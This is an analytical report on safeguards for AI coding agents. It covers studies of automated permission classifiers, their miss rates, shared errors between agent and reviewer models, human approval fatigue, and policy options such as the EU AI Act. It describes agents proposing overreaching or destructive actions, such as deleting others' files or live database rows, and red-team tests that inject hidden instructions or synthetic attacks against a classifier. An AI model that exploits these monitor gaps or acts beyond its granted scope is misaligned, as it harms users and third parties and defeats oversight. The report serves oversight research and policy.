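*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that auto mode missed 81 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17 percent. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload. More than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files within the project.

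In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated those tasks with newer versions of three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files. The request doesn't mention ownership, but the answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. Of the 143 overreaching actions, 132 broke unstated limits like this one. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

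| Reviewer | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, limits stated | Authorized actions blocked, original request | Authorized actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for Claude Code rest on only 24 overreaching actions, and its verdicts varied: it missed between 10 and 16 when it judged the same actions repeatedly. Still, a single sentence stating the limits improved both error rates for every product, whereas switching to a stronger model did not reliably help. The agents also behaved better, proposing no overreaching actions in 384 runs when all the tasks were repeated with the limits stated. Ordinary users may not do as well, because Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, while a user has to think of them beforehand.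 Reviewing a plan would be a natural time to do so.

Better evidence about what a command does also helps. Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer that first runs each command in a sandbox, a disposable copy of the workspace, and then judges the effects. On the 102 tasks with a hidden destructive tool, harm fell from 63 percent with auto mode's classifier to 7 percent with this reviewer. Both used the same substitute model, so the figures don't measure the product as sold. The method adds about half a second to each allowed command, and it can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox.

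### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared flagged sessions from everyday use and found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, which corresponds to damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a company's working database. Auto mode also had a lower rate of unrequested harm at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

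Because users chose their own mode, the manual group may have included more high-stakes work. Suppose, in either mode, 10 percent of flagged sessions involving live systems contained serious unrequested harm, and 1 percent of other sessions did. If 59 percent of the manual sessions and 16 percent of the auto mode sessions involved live systems, the results would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even if the mode made no difference. The mix of work may not have differed that much, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap. Users who sought out a new feature may also have been more experienced or given clearer instructions.

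The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, harmful sessions would have been more common in auto mode, despite making up a lower share of those flagged. But auto mode also lets an agent work longer without stopping, which gives it more chances to do harm in each session and could make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it examined. The comparison gives some reason to think auto mode is no more dangerous than typical manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

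### How the default changed

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, still recommended using it in isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall 2026, *PSA*). People who had already chosen another mode kept it, although Claude Code might show them a one-time offer to switch.

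At first, large companies and developers who pay by usage still had to opt in to auto mode. By November 12, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended scripts and sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers, extending it beyond programming.

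Other companies have also introduced automated review, though not all of them have changed their defaults. Codex lets the user choose who reviews requests to go beyond its sandbox. By the end of April, automated review covered most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed. Cursor also has an automated reviewer, as does Qwen Code, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

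### Errors that agent and reviewer share

The main objection to automated review is that it removes friction by taking people out of the review. An agent and a reviewer trained on similar data may misunderstand a request in the same way, and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Claude Code's classifier, for example, is by default a Claude model that checks the work of other Claude models.

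Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simpler version of this problem. They had 15 language models judge whether claims were true, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

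Suppose two models each accept 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, they would both accept the same 1 percent. Reading the models' judgments from their internal activity, the researchers found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. With those correlations, both models would accept 4.2 percent and 3.3 percent of false claims, respectively. Halving both models' error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the shared rate to 2 percent. Using another company's model as the reviewer may therefore help less than using a more accurate one. In the actual measurements, pairs from different families shared slightly fewer errors by one method and slightly more by another.

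These numbers come from judging factual claims, not reviewing actions, so they don't carry over directly. Anthropic's 17 percent miss rate already includes some shared error, because the agent had proposed those 52 actions. But the sample leaves out any mistake that the agent, the user and later checks all overlooked.

A human reviewer may also know things that neither model does. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the reviewers usually failed because nobody had told them the limits. A user who knows that a folder belongs to a colleague can refuse to delete it, even if that fact appears nowhere in the conversation.

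Defenders of automated review answer that few users apply such knowledge when prompts arrive every few seconds, so the fair comparison is with habitual clicking. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that frequent prompts push people to turn off protection or to write rules that allow almost anything. A reviewer that misses one overreaching action in six is a clear improvement for those users, but it may not be for someone who reads every command on a project they know well.

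The companies do not present automated review as a complete replacement. OpenAI warns that its reviewer guarantees nothing, and Trębacz and colleagues caution that the reviewer is not meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. That is hard once auto mode is the default, because no prompt alerts the user to a high-stakes change that the classifier lets through. The user has to recognize the risk before the agent starts work, or already have a rule that forces a prompt for that kind of action.

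## How to assess an oversight requirement for AI agents

Companies have so far decided for themselves when a person must approve an agent's action, and several now require approval less often. Governments could instead set the requirement by law. The European Union has already passed a law that requires human oversight of some AI systems, though that requirement does not apply yet.

### What the EU AI Act requires

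The AI Act applies these duties only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, which puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product, specify them for the deployer (the organization that uses it) to carry out, or do both.

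The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or reverse that output. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts the system safely. The strictest duty concerns systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

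Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of their "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. But awareness is a weak remedy. Urging Mackworth's subjects to be especially attentive had no effect, and developers who knew of incidents with agents approved more actions without close review than developers who knew of none. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the duty will be hard to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the context of its use.

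*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more capable systems are harder to supervise, because users come to trust an accurate system and are then less likely to notice its failures. It criticizes Article 14 for neither acknowledging nor seriously addressing such problems. The current text of Article 14 does acknowledge automation bias, but its only remedy is the general duty to make oversight effective.

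The deployer controls much of the context in which oversight happens, such as how many cases an overseer handles in a day. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. But deployers remain free to organize their own resources, and the AI Act sets no minimum time for a decision.

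Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A regulator could ask for such a figure as proof that people can oversee the system "effectively", but a provider could equally argue that a clear display and a stop button are enough.

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, and a year later for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027, for the first group and August 2, 2028, for the second.

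### Which agents the Act covers

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definitions cover them, so an agent is subject to the oversight duties only if it counts as high-risk. The document describes the Commission's thinking on agents as preliminary.

For systems that aren't part of a regulated product, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point to a closed list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk. Programming is not one of the eight areas, so an agent that repairs an online shop's tax calculation would not be high-risk, even if it could delete the shop's customer records.

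Marketing can change whether a system is classified as high-risk. In the same draft, the European Commission says that a system presented as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless its maker consistently excludes the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. Makers of general-purpose agents may therefore have to choose between advertising fewer uses and accepting heavier duties.

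Under the draft guidelines, a provider also can't avoid the high-risk category merely by adding a human reviewer, and it can't split a task among several agents and have each one assessed separately. The guidelines are not binding. Separate guidance on how to meet the high-risk requirements is still to come, and it could explain how a provider should demonstrate effective oversight.

### Britain and the United States

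On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He hopes to reach a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The first of the four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in".

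This is a call for an agreement and creates no legal duty. Its wording is still useful because researchers can test whether people can tell when an agent is going wrong. The evidence behind the call comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

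The closest U.S. rules are state laws on automated decisions about people. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers technology that materially influences important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Developers must supply instructions for human oversight (Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*), and people have a right to meaningful human review of an adverse outcome (DLA Piper, 2026). But the law exempts routine decisions, procedural tasks and cybersecurity, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), so it probably doesn't cover most work by coding agents.

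California's rules start on the same day. The National Law Review explains that they apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Consumers can opt out of its use unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. A business might avoid the California rules by having a person make the decision, whereas in Europe adding a person does not by itself change a system's classification. California's approach therefore depends heavily on whether that person makes the decision or just confirms what the system proposes.

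Forkast reports that none of the main state laws treats agents as a separate category, and that no federal guidance harmonizes those laws. Federal policy currently leans away from new mandates. When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord on AI in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Some federal agencies are also reading existing safeguards narrowly. In August, the government's personnel office told agencies that using AI to support the evaluation of job applicants probably does not require stricter risk management (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026).

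### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that an oversight mandate can be harmful as well as ineffective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight. The mandate then makes flawed systems seem legitimate. An agency can justify adopting a questionable algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and when the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can shift the blame to that person.

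Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that justification.

Poor oversight that catches a few errors is better than none if the agency would have used the same system anyway. But if the agency adopts the system because oversight is promised, the requirement is partly the cause of the errors that reviewers miss.

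Others want to make the supervisor's job better. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the human in the loop needs "a real job", and that oversight should cost a little at the start and save much more later. The Act's requirements for training, authority and support follow similar reasoning. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues provides some evidence for this view, since its most informative prompts more than halved the approval of unsafe requests.

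In an opinion piece quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), Green warned against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes his observation that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, which can make careful review difficult. A requirement for careful review also achieves little if nobody pays for the reviewers. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts.

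Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that it combines oversight with other requirements. Article 14 presents oversight as a protection particularly against risks that remain after the provider has met those requirements. Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors in real time. A stop button is useful once someone has noticed a problem by any means. People who appeal a decision about themselves have the motive, and often the information, to find a mistake that a busy reviewer would miss.

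The evidence from approval prompts supports Green's claim about what people can do more strongly than his claim about legitimacy. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but no study of agents has measured whether a mandate leads organizations to adopt systems they would otherwise reject. In coding, companies have cited the same evidence that human review is weak as a reason to have it less often.

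### How far the car evidence carries over

Unlike the studies of agents, the studies of cars cover years of ordinary use and include serious crashes. Some findings about cars should also apply to agents because they concern people more than machines. Drivers learned to give the signal that ended an alert, and programmers can similarly learn to press the approve key. The rental-car studies also give reason for caution about testing people on something they don't own, as Anthropic did with testers who weren't working on their own projects.

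The seat belt analogy is weaker when it comes to who gets hurt. A seat belt mainly protects its wearer, so opponents of the interlock could say the choice belonged to the car's owner. An agent's mistake may harm other people, by exposing a customer's data or destroying a colleague's work. The agent's user therefore has less to lose from careless approval than an unbelted driver has from a crash, and legislators have a better reason to intervene. Partly automated driving is a closer comparison in this respect, because both BlueCruise crashes killed people outside the Ford.

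Cars and AI agents also differ in who controls the product once people are using it. A car owner could disconnect an interlock at home, and NHTSA's authority over the car had ended at the first sale. A company that runs its agent's model on its own servers can refuse to continue without an approval, log every answer and change the control quickly. Tesla can already do some of this by suspending Autopilot. But the company loses this control if users run a freely available model on their own computers, because they can change the software much as the car owner could change the wiring.

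Users can also get around a control enforced remotely. Auto mode's classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request. Anthropic explains that the user can still leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anyone drafting a legal requirement would have to specify whether users keep these options.

Users can also switch AI agents more easily than cars. An annoyed driver can turn the automation off, but buying a different car is expensive. A programmer can install a different agent in minutes and keep working on the same files. A rule that binds only some providers may therefore move the riskiest work to others, which would make the regulated providers' logs look better.

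Agents are easier to supervise than cars in two respects. An agent can wait an hour while someone investigates a command, but a car on a highway can't wait for its driver to think. Researchers can also test users safely by showing them a fake dangerous command that never runs, while testing drivers with a stationary truck on a public road would put them at risk. Regulators of agents can therefore demand evidence of how often users stop dangerous commands, and regulators of cars rarely have comparable evidence about drivers.

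### A simple measure of detection

A control protects people only if it is on and if the reviewer notices the danger. This gives a simple measure:

share of dangerous actions caught = (share of use with the control on) × (share caught when it is on)

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the share of dangerous actions that users would stop through approval prompts. Prompts were on at the start of 75 percent of Claude Code's interactive sessions, and the testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Multiplying the two gives 10.2 percent, so of every 1,000 dangerous actions, users would stop 102. They would approve another 648, and the remaining 250 would run without a prompt. For long sessions, where testers caught only about 5 percent, the estimate falls to just under 4 percent.

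The estimate combines a 75 percent figure from customers doing their own work with a 13.6 percent detection rate from paid testers. With 1,053 testers, sampling error gives a range of about 12 to 16 percent for the detection rate, but the rate among customers could differ from the testers' by much more than that.

The calculation also assumes that dangerous actions are equally common with prompts on and off. If sessions without prompts run longer and contain half of all dangerous actions, the share caught falls to about 7 percent. If people turn prompts off mainly in isolated environments, where mistakes do little damage, the share of harmful actions caught could approach 13.6 percent.

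The calculation also treats every session that starts with prompts on as fully covered. This overstates coverage, because many users have saved rules that let commands run without a prompt, and some of the sessions may have started in auto mode. But the calculation ignores users who turn prompts off and still interrupt the agent when it goes wrong. If they stopped 10 percent of the dangerous actions in their sessions, the total would rise by 2.5 percentage points.

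Even with these corrections, the share of problems that reviewers notice matters more than the share of users who keep the prompts on. If every user kept the prompts on, the share caught would rise only from 10 to 14 percent. Doubling the share that reviewers notice would raise it to 20 percent, even if no user changed their settings. A law that only banned opt-outs would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved.

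The measure also helps to gauge Green's concern, because a small increase in use can cancel the benefit of a weak control. If oversight stops 10 percent of dangerous actions but reassures organizations into using agents 12 percent more, slightly more dangerous actions get through than with no oversight at all. If a control stops 89 percent, as auto mode did with the testers' commands, use would have to grow more than ninefold to cancel the gain. Extra use also brings benefits, so more dangerous actions would not necessarily make the outcome worse overall.

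### Two model rules

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two rules. One requires a person to approve every action an agent takes. The other requires approval only for irreversible actions, and requires providers to publish how often dangerous actions are caught. That rate covers only part of the comparison, so the table adds six questions drawn from experience with cars and coding agents.

| Question | Approval of every action | Approval of irreversible actions, with published detection rates |
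|---|---|---|
| What does the proxy signal show? | That someone pressed a key | The same, but the published rate shows how much the key press is worth |
| How heavy is the burden? | It grows with every step the agent takes | It depends on how many actions are irreversible |
| How common are false alarms? | Nearly every prompt concerns a harmless action | Less common, but many irreversible actions are also harmless |
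| Who bears the harm of a missed danger? | The user and other people | The same, though prompts concentrate on harm that lasts |
| Who may switch it off? | No one, but users can change products | No one for irreversible actions, so fewer users have a reason to leave |
| Do planted faults test detection? | Not required | Required in practice, because no rate can be calculated without known dangers |

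If users must approve every action, an inspector can check compliance easily, nobody has to argue about which actions count as irreversible, and there is a complete record of who approved what. However, Green worries about this kind of record because it lets a provider blame a user for approving the 600th prompt of the day.

The rule would also produce far more prompts than agents do now. In a session of 1,000 actions, a reviewer might catch 17 percent of the dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts, as the testers did early on, and 5 percent in the other 950, as they did later, for an average of 5.6 percent. At that rate, the rule would catch a smaller share of dangerous actions than the present voluntary arrangement, even if no one could turn the control off.

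Suppose the second rule requires approval for 20 of the 1,000 actions, these include 80 percent of the dangerous ones, and 90 percent of use stays with agents that follow the rule. These three numbers are invented. Because each session has so few prompts, the early rate of 17 percent might apply throughout.

| Arrangement | Dangerous actions that need approval | Use with the control on | Caught when on | Total caught |
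|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Present voluntary prompts | 100% | 75% | 13.6% | 10% |
| Every action, nobody leaves | 100% | 100% | 5.6% | 6% |
| Every action, a quarter of use moves to unregulated agents | 100% | 75% | 5.6% | 4% |
| Irreversible actions, ordinary prompts | 80% | 90% | 17% | 12% |
| Irreversible actions, more informative prompts | 80% | 90% | 29% | 21% |

The last row is based on the assumption that better prompts raise detection by the same proportion as in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where refusals of unsafe requests rose from 45 to 76 percent. This is optimistic because unsafe requests were far more common in that experiment than they are likely to be in everyday use.

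The figures for approving every action depend on approval fatigue being real. If the fall from 17 to 5 percent came from differences between testers, extra prompts would do less damage, and approving every action could match or beat approving only irreversible ones on detection. Yan's participants judged excessive actions no better when they saw fewer prompts, which is a reason for caution. If users catch 13.6 percent under either rule, approving only irreversible actions would stop about 10 percent of dangerous actions. Approving everything would stop almost 14 percent if nobody left, but it would require 50 times as many prompts.

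The burden an oversight rule places on users also affects whether the rule lasts. Requiring approval for every action burdens all users and can stop their legitimate work, and this combination seems most likely to provoke repeal. A rule that interrupts people 20 times in 1,000 actions gives them less reason to object.

Even in the most favorable row, four out of five dangerous actions get through. The duty to publish detection rates may therefore do more good than the approvals. A provider that had to report a 12 percent detection rate would face pressure to add isolation or automated review, and a buyer could compare products before trusting one with live systems.

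Published rates are useful only if the tests are fair. A provider could plant obvious dangers, or train its users and software on the test cases. Outside testers can prevent some of this. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic only some of the successful ones. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2 percent of those it had caught before. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Officials testing human reviewers could keep the planted commands secret in the same way.

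The rate should also cover every planted danger, including those that never trigger a prompt. In the example with ordinary prompts, users catch 17 percent of the dangerous commands they see, but 12 percent of all dangerous commands. A provider that reported the higher figure could improve its score by classifying fewer actions as irreversible. Providers should also publish the share of harmless actions refused, to expose indiscriminate refusal.

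A fair test also has to separate the effect of the control from that of the agent. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack several agents with hidden instructions. None of its 720 attempts on three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, compared with 5.83 percent of attempts on an OpenAI model with automated review. But only 0.09 percent of attempts on the latest Claude models succeeded even without auto mode, so most of the difference came from the models. A buyer who saw only the scores with review on would know which product resisted the attacks better, but not how much the review contributed.

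Small companies might struggle to test enough people. With 50 planted commands and a true rate near 14 percent, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish a poor control from a mediocre one. A regulator could pool results across companies that use the same agent, or let the provider run the test for all of them. Planting commands in everyday work would give more realistic results than hiring testers, but it would interrupt users and might make them more alert. If that alertness lasted, the test would improve oversight, but the results would no longer apply to users who never encounter a planted command.
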